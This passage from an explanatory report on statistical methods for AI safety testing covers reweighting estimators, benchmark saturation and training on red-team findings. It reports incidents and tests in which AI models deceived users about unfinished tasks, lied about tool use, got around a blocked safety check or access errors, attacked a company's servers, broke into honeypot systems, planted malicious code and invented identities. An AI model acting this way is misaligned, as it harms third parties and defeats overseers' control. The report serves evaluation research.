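The formula assumes that the policy can draw the same input twice, but evaluators normally label each input only once. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) adapts the weighting to that case. Before label m, the evaluator knows the results for m − 1 inputs and needs to estimate only the rest. The new result, divided by N q_m, estimates what the remaining inputs contribute to the failure rate. Adding the known results, divided by N, gives an unbiased estimate for the whole pool. This holds whatever the earlier results were, so the policy can use them to set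 the next probabilities.

Averaging these estimates over all M labels gives a valid but lopsided result, because early labels count more than later ones. With purely random selection of 100 inputs from a pool of 1,000, the first label gets a weight of 1.10 and the last 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recombine the estimates into the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE):

LURE = (1/M) Σ v_m L_m

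v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Here L_m is the result for the mth input that the policy picked, and v_m is its weight. The parts of the weight work as follows:

- q_m is the probability with which the policy picked that input at that step, given everything that had happened before.
- N − m + 1 is the number of inputs still unlabeled at that step, so random selection would have picked this one with probability 1/(N − m + 1).
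- The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) divides the random probability by the actual one. It is below 1 for inputs that the policy favored and above 1 for those it neglected. Subtracting 1 leaves the size of the correction.
- (N − M)/(N − m) adjusts the correction for sampling without repeats. It rises to 1 for the last label and shrinks toward zero as the budget approaches the size of the pool, since a fully labeled pool needs no correction.

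Suppose 100 inputs are labeled from a pool of 1,000. The last label gets a weight of 0.1 if the policy was ten times as likely as random selection to pick that input, and 10 if it was one-tenth as likely. For the first label, those weights are about 0.19 and 9.1. With random selection, every weight is exactly 1.

LURE requires that each unlabeled input have a positive chance of selection at every step, and that the evaluator know that chance for the input the policy picks. Farquhar and colleagues calculate that if the policy gives some inputs no chance of selection, the expected estimate is too low by exactly the amount those inputs contribute, as if the model had passed on all of them.

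A policy that always takes the top-ranked input violates the condition, because it selects that input with probability 1 and all others with probability 0. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making such a policy epsilon-greedy, which also limits the weights. With ε = 0.1, every unlabeled input has at least one-tenth of the chance it would have under random selection, so no weight can exceed 10.

### Reweighting the toy run

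The toy evaluator can apply the same correction to whole categories. Category A accounts for 10% of use but received 90% of the tests, so each result there gets a weight of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. The weights are 12 for B and 6 for C. Averaging the weighted results is the same as multiplying each category's observed failure rate by its share of use and adding up the products. The expected total is 3.2%, the true prevalence.

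A single run can still be far off. If W_h is category h's share of use, p_h its failure rate and n_h its number of tests, the variance of the estimate is

Σ W_h² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h

For the 900/50/50 split, this gives a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would have a standard error of 0.56 points, and about 290 random tests would be as precise as the reweighted run. The 100 tests in B and C account for 98% of the variance. One failure in B raises the estimate by 1.2 points, as much as 108 failures in A.

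With probability 22%, B and C both show no failures and the estimate falls to about 2%. The usual standard error formula uses the observed failure rates, so B and C appear to contribute no uncertainty. The calculated standard error is therefore smallest, at about 0.13 points, when the run has missed the most. The evaluator would report a rate of 2.0% with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%, which excludes the true value.

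These category weights are also reliable only if the policy fixed the split before running the 1,000 tests. If the split depends on earlier results, a category's observed failure rate can be biased. Suppose a policy tests a category once and tests it again only if the first test fails. With a true failure rate of 20%, the observed rate averages 12%, because the policy never retests after a lucky first pass. Weighting each test according to its selection probability when it was chosen, as LURE does, avoids this bias as long as the policy never reduces a category's chance of selection to zero.

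### Active testing of language models

Concentrating tests on likely failures can make the estimate of a failure rate more precise, if the results are weighted correctly. If an evaluator could draw each input with probability proportional to its loss, every weighted result would equal the average loss, so one test would be enough. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so active testing uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict them.

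*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) made active testing computationally practical for large models. Earlier methods retrained the surrogate as new labels arrived. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few randomly chosen labeled examples in the surrogate's prompt and kept the surrogate fixed after that. The policy favored inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagreed, and LURE corrected the estimate.

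They tested this on four text-classification tasks, including movie reviews and hate speech, with Llama 2 models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters as targets. Compared with random selection of the same number of labels, active testing typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25% to 50%, with a median of 32%. The 7B model worked well as a surrogate even for the 70B target. The policy could also choose inputs using only the surrogate's uncertainty, so the evaluator needed to run the target only on the selected inputs.

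Using a surrogate model alongside the target partly addresses the problem of confident errors. If the target is confidently wrong and the surrogate disagrees, the input gets high priority. But if both models make the same mistake, the input looks easy. A policy that relies only on the surrogate's uncertainty also loses the signal from disagreement.

Active testing failed in one setting, where the 70B model was the surrogate for a 70B target on movie reviews, although the 7B surrogate worked well there. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. Among the 45 examples with the highest losses, 75% were mislabeled, and the problem disappeared after they removed the 136 examples above a lower loss threshold. Both models probably gave the right answer to the mislabeled examples with confidence, so the policy rarely picked them. When it did, the wrong label produced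 a large apparent error, which LURE multiplied by a large weight. A safety judge's mistakes could cause the same problem. In the toy system, a single false failure in category B would add 1.2 points to the estimate.

On MMLU, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, active testing still beat random selection in most cases but not in the most difficult setting. Berrada and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the error from a single run by resampling its weighted results. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. This method resamples only losses that the run observed, so it would share the weakness of the 0.13-point standard error in the toy example.

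### Spreading labels across strata

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE did not carry over well to models that write out their answers. Neither of the two versions they tested beat random selection on any of four benchmarks. Uncertainty about individual words is a poor signal because a model can phrase one answer in many ways, but a measure based on meaning didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights on individual inputs, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target.

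Their alternative divides the pool into groups, or strata, and works as follows:

1. Have the surrogate answer each question ten times, and measure how much the answers differ in meaning.
2. Put the questions with no variation in one stratum, and divide the rest into four equal strata by amount of variation.
3. Decide how many questions to label in each stratum.
4. Pick those questions at random within each stratum, and weight each stratum's average loss by its share of the pool.

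Step 3 adapts a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman devised, which assigns labels in proportion to a stratum's size times the standard deviation of its losses. This minimizes the variance of the estimate for a given set of strata. The toy system shows what the ideal version could achieve:

| Design | Tests in A, B and C | Expected failures found | Standard error | Chance of no failures in C |
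| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive run, reweighted | 900, 50, 50 | 181.5 | 1.04 points | 36% |
| Random sample | About 100, 600, 300 | 32 | 0.56 points | 0.2% |
| Fixed split by use | 100, 600, 300 | 32 | 0.53 points | 0.2% |
| Neyman allocation | 282, 421, 297 | 67 | 0.45 points | 0.2% |

Neyman's split finds twice as many failures as a random sample and estimates prevalence more precisely, but the evaluator would need to know the failure rates before running any tests.

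Liu and colleagues approximate the standard deviation with √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p measures how consistently the surrogate answers the questions in a stratum. Without the added 0.75, a stratum whose questions the surrogate always answers the same way would get almost no labels, even though the target might be wrong there. Because the square root can't exceed 0.5, no stratum gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another, apart from rounding. In the toy run, by contrast, category A got 108 times as many tests as B, relative to use.

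The savings are correspondingly modest. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same precision, averaging 22.9% fewer over the four benchmarks. On a graduate-level science benchmark, with GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 random ones. In a separate comparison on one benchmark, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of that for random selection, close to the 82.8% for an ideal Neyman split of the same strata.

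Liu and colleagues set the allocation before they see any of the target's results, so they can't redirect later tests in response to a failure. This makes their method less useful for finding new failures once testing has begun. They also used only benchmarks with checkable answers, and they note that noisy grading makes open-ended tasks harder. Both studies measured ordinary mistakes on benchmark questions, so neither shows how much active testing would save for harmful behavior that is much rarer.

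Active testing can be biased in practice. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, examined an active-testing estimator on a news-classification task where the model's true accuracy was 69.5%. With 60 to 100 labels, its average estimate was consistently too high. The root mean squared error stayed between 0.034 and 0.036 for budgets of 10 to 100 labels because random variation shrank as the bias grew. Evaluators therefore need to check bias separately from total error to know whether a correction works.

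### What reweighting leaves unrepaired

Reweighting can correct an average, but it adds no information about areas that got few tests. Van Tulder and Loog show this with an artificial dataset in which two small clusters each hold 1% of the points. A simple classifier chose examples near the center, and these were given correct importance weights. A more flexible classifier trained on those weighted examples did worse than one trained on a random sample, because few of the examples came from the small clusters. Similarly, reweighting in the toy system gives category C its proper influence on the estimate, but the evaluator still has only fifty tests from which to learn how the model fails there.

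Reweighting helps less with training than with measurement. Farquhar and colleagues found that it improved linear regression but often had no effect on neural networks or made them worse. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, 2021) tested it on a type of network less prone to overfitting. Reweighting with LURE removed the bias from their risk estimates, but training with it did not improve the networks' predictions. They suspect that the extra variance from the weights canceled the benefit.

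The pool sets a more basic limit on reweighting. LURE estimates the average over the pool, so it can recover prevalence only if the pool represents the reference distribution. If the pool contains only English prompts, no weighting can reveal failures that occur only in Swahili. Even a representative pool may be too small. A random pool of 100 inputs from the toy system has a 55% chance of containing none of the failing inputs in C, in which case labeling the whole pool would not reveal them.

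### Why red teaming often has no usable weights

Free-form red teaming usually has no fixed pool of prompts. To weight a prompt, an evaluator would need to know how likely it is in the reference distribution and how likely the attacker was to write it. Nobody can calculate the second probability for a human red teamer. For an attacker model, multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability that the model writes an exact text from one set of instructions. But a system that also rewrites, filters and selects prompts may produce the same text through many different sequences of steps, which this calculation doesn't cover. The probability that an ordinary user would send that exact text is also usually unknown.

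When Microsoft's CART system draws categories by Thompson sampling, an evaluator could in principle calculate or simulate each category's chance of being drawn, then use weights to correct for how often it appears. But an attacker model writes the tests, and they are not a random sample of use in that category. The failure rate within each category would therefore still depend heavily on the attacker, even after reweighting.

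Reweighting over inputs is hard even in simplified experiments. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random inputs make small models produce a particular token, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The importance-sampling methods it compares require the exact probability of each input. For the rarest tokens, those methods often found no inputs that produced them, so their estimates were zero.

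The calculation is much easier if the prompt stays fixed and only the model's answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from the altered version and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, both of which can be computed from the models. The estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

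This method shares LURE's condition, so the altered model must be able to produce every answer the original could. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this by mixing some of the original model's word probabilities into the altered model's at each step, much as epsilon-greedy mixes in random choices.

A positive probability can still be too small to help. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights to make a chosen rare output more common, then correct the estimate for that change. In tests with small models, they estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

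Yang and colleagues warn that this training can concentrate on a few easily found ways for the event to happen. Samples from the altered model may then all have similar weights, which makes the estimate look stable, while other ways of reaching the event never appear. They write that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths." The toy run had the same problem, since its calculated standard error was smallest when two categories showed no failures.

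These methods also estimate risk for one prompt at a time, so evaluators still have to choose the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even non-adversarial rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording of a request can be badly wrong for another.

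## How past findings become benchmarks and training data

A failure that testers find in one round of testing usually influences later rounds, and often the model too. Developers can use it in several ways:

- They rerun the same input on each new version of the model to check that the failure has not come back. Software developers call this a regression test.
- They add the input to a benchmark and compare models on it.
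- They use it as a seed, from which people or an attacker model write similar tests.
- They train the model to handle it better.

All of these uses are reasonable. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, along with new rounds of automated red teaming. But each use can raise a model's scores without making undiscovered failures less common.

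After category A is repaired in the toy system, about 1.2% of use still ends in failure. A regression suite made from the adaptive run's failing prompts would not show this. About 180 of its roughly 181 prompts come from A, so the repair cuts the suite's failure rate from 100% to under 1%, and training on the one or two remaining prompts brings it to zero.

Using the failures as seeds makes the suite larger but hardly any broader. With ten variations of each prompt, it has about 1,800 items, more than 99% of them from A. The variations are useful for checking whether the repair covers all of A or only the original prompts, but they reveal almost nothing about B and C.

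### What new datasets inherit from old ones

Researchers also build on each other's findings. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets, mainly to build new attacks or to train or evaluate models. Some had few alternatives when they started. Others wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers, which is a good scientific reason but keeps the field testing the same things.

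Practitioners who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm too. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely asked whether such a taxonomy was complete. The same interviewee kept only the prompts whose responses an automated safety classifier had labeled harmful. This filter makes the prompts given to later models depend on both past models' failures and the classifier's definition of harm.

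Interviewees also complained about repetition. One found that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of the sentences restated the same action. Another made a similar complaint about AdvBench, a jailbreak benchmark.

Repetition makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 500 prompts are really 25 requests, each worded in 20 ways, and a model always treats the different wordings of a request alike. Passing all 500 is then equivalent to passing 25 independent tests, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 11%. For 500 independent prompts, the limit would be 0.6%.

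Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence of academic practice than of how large developers handle their findings. The best public evidence of developers' practice is in their own safety reports.

### How benchmarks saturate

As developers fix the failures on a benchmark, models' scores bunch together near the top and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured this saturation in 60 text benchmarks and found that it was high or very high in 29, including 14 where it was very high.

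Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions, and n is the number of test items, the uncertainty is

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

and the index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls toward 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and values of at least 0.9 very high.

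The √n is unusual because the ordinary formula for sampling error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but this choice can greatly change S. On a benchmark with 10,000 items where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, using √n gives an uncertainty of about 4 points and an S of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Using n gives an uncertainty of about 0.4 points and an S of practically zero, which means the benchmark separates the models easily.

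Akhtar and colleagues report that switching from √n to n barely changes the order of the benchmarks (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same saturation group. The ranking therefore depends much less on this choice than the count of 29 does.

The index also doesn't distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which all the leading models are stuck at low scores. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as scores bunching near the benchmark's ceiling, but they use the highest score so far as the ceiling. If the top five models all scored about 30%, the benchmark would therefore get a high index too. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading a high index as a sign that models have mastered the task.

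There is only weak evidence that benchmarks saturate steadily with age as developers keep optimizing for them. Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues still describe age as a main predictor of saturation, because it had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included other properties.

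Size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This is partly because of the formula, in which a larger n shrinks the uncertainty and so lowers S. There was also no sign that keeping test items private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that saturation weakens any inference from small differences in score, though it does not make a benchmark invalid. They cite a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

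Small differences can matter more for safety than for general ability, though. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of known jailbreaks on requests about nonviolent crime, in which GPT-5's reasoning model responded safely 99.5% of the time and its predecessor, o3, 98.5%. This means o3 failed three times as often. A safety benchmark with scores close to 100% may still be useful if it has enough items to measure the remaining failures.

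### Replacing easy cases with hard ones

When a benchmark saturates, its maintainers usually remove the easy items and collect harder ones, often from cases that current models get wrong. This lets the benchmark distinguish between models again but changes what a score means.

Suppose the developer in the toy example repairs A, retires the old suite and wants 200 new cases on which the repaired model fails. At a prevalence of 1.2%, finding them by random search takes about 16,700 tests. If the model responds the same way each time, it fails all 200, so its failure rate is zero on the old suite and 100% on the new one, although the model has not changed.

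A benchmark made from one model's failures also puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail on 500 of the same 10,000 requests, and 300 of those failures are shared. On a benchmark made from the first model's 500 failures, the first model fails every time and the second fails 60% of the time. This benchmark leaves out the 200 requests on which only the second model fails. A benchmark made from the second model's failures would reverse the result. A new model can therefore seem safer than an old one because the test consists of the old one's mistakes.

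OpenAI's safety reports document this kind of replacement over more than a year. In August 2025, OpenAI described its standard set of requests for disallowed content as "relatively saturated". Recent models had near-perfect scores, so the set could no longer show small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing it and introduced Production Benchmarks, a harder set with longer conversations. OpenAI described the new set as representative of production data.

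In the GPT-5.2 card that December, OpenAI changed the description, writing that it had built the evaluations around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses" and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra repeat both statements. The new wording may reflect a change in the benchmark or only a clearer account of it, but a reader who relied on the first description could easily have mistaken the scores for rates in ordinary use.

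Hard cases are useful to a developer who wants to study or repair failures, because they produce far more failures per test than ordinary traffic does. The drawback is that long-run trends become difficult to follow. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

Results on hard test cases can also differ from results in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new version of Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. The simulations may have made the problem look worse than it is, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a rare problem. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

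The same report shows how a developer can check whether a model has improved on more than past failures. OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts: conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, fact-heavy conversations from ordinary use, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than its predecessor on all three. If OpenAI had fixed only the mistakes that users had reported, errors should have fallen more on the first set than on the others.

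On the user-flagged set, OpenAI separately measured how often GPT-6 Astra repeated the specific error a user had reported and how often it made any error at all. Astra improved on Sol by both measures.

### Reusing a hidden test set

Developers can overfit to a holdout, a test set they keep separate from the training data, even if they never train on it. If they repeatedly test a model on the holdout and use the scores to decide what to change, the model's design gradually incorporates information about the holdout.

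An extreme case shows how much someone can learn about a holdout from a few total scores. Suppose a holdout has 1,000 requests, and a model should answer some and refuse the others. Someone who knows nothing about the requests submits 100 lists of random guesses and sees only the total score for each list. By luck, about half the lists score above 50%. The guesser reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 100 lists on each request. The resulting answers score about 60% on this holdout, but nothing in this process would help with new requests. With 1,000 lists, the score rises to about 79%.

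Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions. The danger comes from the feedback, rather than from the number of models alone. If someone fixes k models before seeing any scores, then with at least 95% probability every score on n test items is within

√(ln(40k) / (2n))

of that model's true accuracy. With 1,000 items, this is 6.4 points for 100 models and 7.3 points for 1,000. The error in the guessing example rises from about 10 points to 29 over the same range.

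Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Someone submitting random guesses then learns nothing from most of them. They prove that the error in the best reported score grows only very slowly with the number of submissions.

Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed another approach in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). A program compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. Analysts can then run a very large number of checks, as long as few expose overfitting.

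In practice, reusing a test set has often done less damage than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, tested this on ImageNet, whose test set researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The team collected new images by closely following the original procedure, and the classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them.

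But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the later gains should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had selected the new images.

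This reassurance applies best to developers who use a benchmark only to choose between versions of a model, and much less to those who train on their findings. ImageNet researchers learned one score per attempt and did not train on the test images, whereas a developer who trains on a failing prompt uses its full content and can directly teach the model a response to it.

The two kinds of test set also differ in how they were collected. ImageNet's original test images came from the same collection process as its training images, so success on one was good evidence about the other. Testers collect safety findings because the model failed on them, and their search may have covered only part of the model's behavior. A developer can overfit to such a collection even if the model generalizes perfectly within it, as when the developer in the toy example repairs all of A.

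Small errors also matter more when failures are rare. If a classifier's accuracy is 75%, overstating it by one percentage point makes little difference. In the repaired toy system, where 1.2% of use ends in failure, the same overstatement would hide most of the remaining failures.

### Training on findings

The GPT-5 card has unusually direct evidence on what happens when a developer trains on known failures. OpenAI identified settings in which earlier reasoning models had been especially prone to deceive users. It built training tasks in those settings, such as coding jobs that the model could not finish, and rewarded the model for admitting that it had not succeeded. It then compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3:

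| Test | Closest training task | o3 failure rate | GPT-5 failure rate | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception in coding tasks | Coding jobs with an obstacle that the model can't remove | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Disabled or failing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about missing images | Requests with important content removed | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| AbstentionBench | Requests with important content removed, in part | 56% | 47% | 16% |

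AbstentionBench is an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. A model fails when it answers anyway. GPT-5 improved on all four tests, but much less on AbstentionBench than on the three that closely resemble its training tasks.

One would expect this pattern if training on past findings helped most on tests similar to those findings. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the tests also differ in other ways. For example, declining a badly posed question may be harder to learn than admitting that an image is missing.

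A second comparison comes from one of OpenAI's prompt injection tests, which used known attacks delivered through connected services. GPT-5.1's reasoning model resisted 64.9% of them. OpenAI reports 97.1% for GPT-5.2, 99.8% for GPT-5.4, and 100% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, OpenAI retired the test as saturated.

Despite its perfect score, Sol was still vulnerable to some injections. The security company Gray Swan tested it with 1,810 attacks from its red-teaming competitions earlier in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

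OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it uses in training. With Astra, the failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18, while the failure rate against Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of about three. The two rates are not equivalent, because GPT-Red's is an average per query and Gray Swan's allows 15 attempts. But converting Gray Swan's figures to rates per attempt, on the rough assumption that attempts are independent, still gives a factor of only about 3.5. Astra appears to have improved considerably more against the attacker used in its training than against Gray Swan's attacks.

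Some of Astra's progress clearly extended beyond the attackers it was trained against. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI used held-out attackers that differed considerably from the ones used in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models.

The gains from training on a measured problem can also carry over well to ordinary use. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic (less likely to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts), OpenAI scored its responses to conversations representative of production data and used the scores as a training reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score of GPT-5's main chat model was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early measurements on a random sample of live responses, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paid users.

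Unlike in the toy repair, OpenAI drew the training conversations from something close to the reference distribution. Training can still miss flattery that the grader doesn't recognize, but the choice of conversations didn't limit training to a few known failures.

The risk is greater with a fixed list of harmful requests. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) warn that higher refusal rates after training on such a list may reflect memorization rather than gains in safety. They also report that their attack method kept working on models after safety training against its earlier findings.

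### Tests that developers build after training

A developer can't train on a test that doesn't exist yet, so a test built after training gives better evidence of generalization. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes two such tests, along with one developed from a real incident.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident centered on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Afterward, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of each answer, or flag, in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. This honeypot tests whether a model stuck on the real problem will break into the off-limits system.

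The other two tests place the model in office or professional work just after something has stopped it. In one, Auto-Review, a safety check in OpenAI's coding tool, has blocked an action. The model fails if it retries something similar or gets around the check. In the other, the model has met a warning or an access error and fails if it works around the restriction. At maximum reasoning effort, the failure rates were as follows:

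| Test | When OpenAI built it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-Review | After Astra's training | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings and access errors | After Astra's training | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | After the Hugging Face incident | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI says it did not build honeypot training tasks to target the third test or to reproduce the incident. It did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions when they came up in other training tasks. The honeypot therefore measures whether a general lesson carries over to a new situation, though one that OpenAI already knew was a problem.

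Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the incident, wrote in a comment quoted by the publication Transformer that seeing specific misbehaviors fall from high rates to about zero seemed "indicative of whack-a-mole". On this view, OpenAI had suppressed particular problems without changing the tendencies that produced them.

A related test from outside OpenAI gives this concern some support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of these, it tried to slip malicious code into outside software projects or invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went beyond its task in only 2 of 500 runs. A score of zero on the honeypot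 therefore did not rule out similar behavior in a somewhat different setting.

The test with warnings and access errors is evidence against the "whack-a-mole" description. OpenAI built this test after it trained Astra, and Astra's failure rate on it was 70% lower than Sol's. Repairs to a few known problems would be unlikely to produce that result unless those problems closely resembled the test. The improvement seems to have extended beyond those problems, but Astra still failed some of the time, so it seems less complete than two scores of zero suggest.

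The results look similar in a wider sample. When OpenAI reran 54,218 past internal coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, but more flags for searching for credentials.

All of these results are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested, which can happen even the first time a test is used. In the honeypot test, Astra often reasoned about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, and in AISI's simulations it frequently considered that the environment might not be real. OpenAI suggests that evaluators can treat a test in which a model reasons about its grading much like one the model has already seen in training.

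A test also stays independent of training for only one generation of models. OpenAI wrote the Auto-Review and warning tests too late to influence Astra's training, but it can use their results when it trains later models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on all three tests.

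## How to detect a region that testing has missed

To detect a missed failure region, an evaluator needs information that does not depend on the test policy. This information can come from random tests, from failures that someone hid or planted on purpose, from a second team, or from users after release.

| Check | What it needs | Result that suggests a blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel random sample | Inputs drawn from the reference distribution | A failure type that the adaptive run never found |
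| Traffic replay | Past conversations, and a way to imitate tools | A new kind of failure, or a forecast well above the old model's rate |
| Hidden category | A category with known failures, removed from everything the test policy uses | The policy finds few of the hidden failures |
| Planted failures | A copy of the target model, altered to fail in chosen situations | The policy misses many of them |
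| Capture–recapture | Two teams that worked independently | Little overlap between their findings |
| Novelty curve | A count of how often each failure type appeared | New types keep appearing at a steady rate |
| Tracing | Failures found after release, and the old test logs | The old tests had little chance of reaching them |

### A parallel random sample

The most direct check is to run some tests chosen without using the policy. In the toy system, C's failure region makes up 0.6% of all use. A random sample of 500 inputs has about a 95% chance of hitting it at least once and finds three failures in C on average. An evaluator whose adaptive run had found nothing in C would see from these failures that the run had missed a region.

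A small sample can be falsely reassuring, since 100 random inputs miss the region more than half the time. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with prevalence p. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a matching figure, that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of showing a failure whose true rate is about 0.003%.

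The judge also has to recognize the failure. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misaligned behavior and found none. They had calculated in advance that finding none in a sample of this size would rule out any new kind with a prevalence of 0.00286% or more. A behavior that common would appear 20 times on average and have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every new kind with at least ten examples, and a larger sample doesn't help if the audit can't detect a behavior at all.

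### Replaying past conversations

A new model has no traffic to sample before release, so OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested, has the new model continue the previous model's conversations. The simulation picks user messages uniformly at random and keeps each conversation up to the chosen message. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders estimate the rates of known kinds. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on live traffic and compare the resulting rates with the earlier estimates.

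The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so even this "representative" sample has known gaps.

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. The results were mixed, as six of the 20 show. Figures are cases per 100,000 responses. Estimates from past failures exist only for disallowed content.

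| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, estimate from past failures | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
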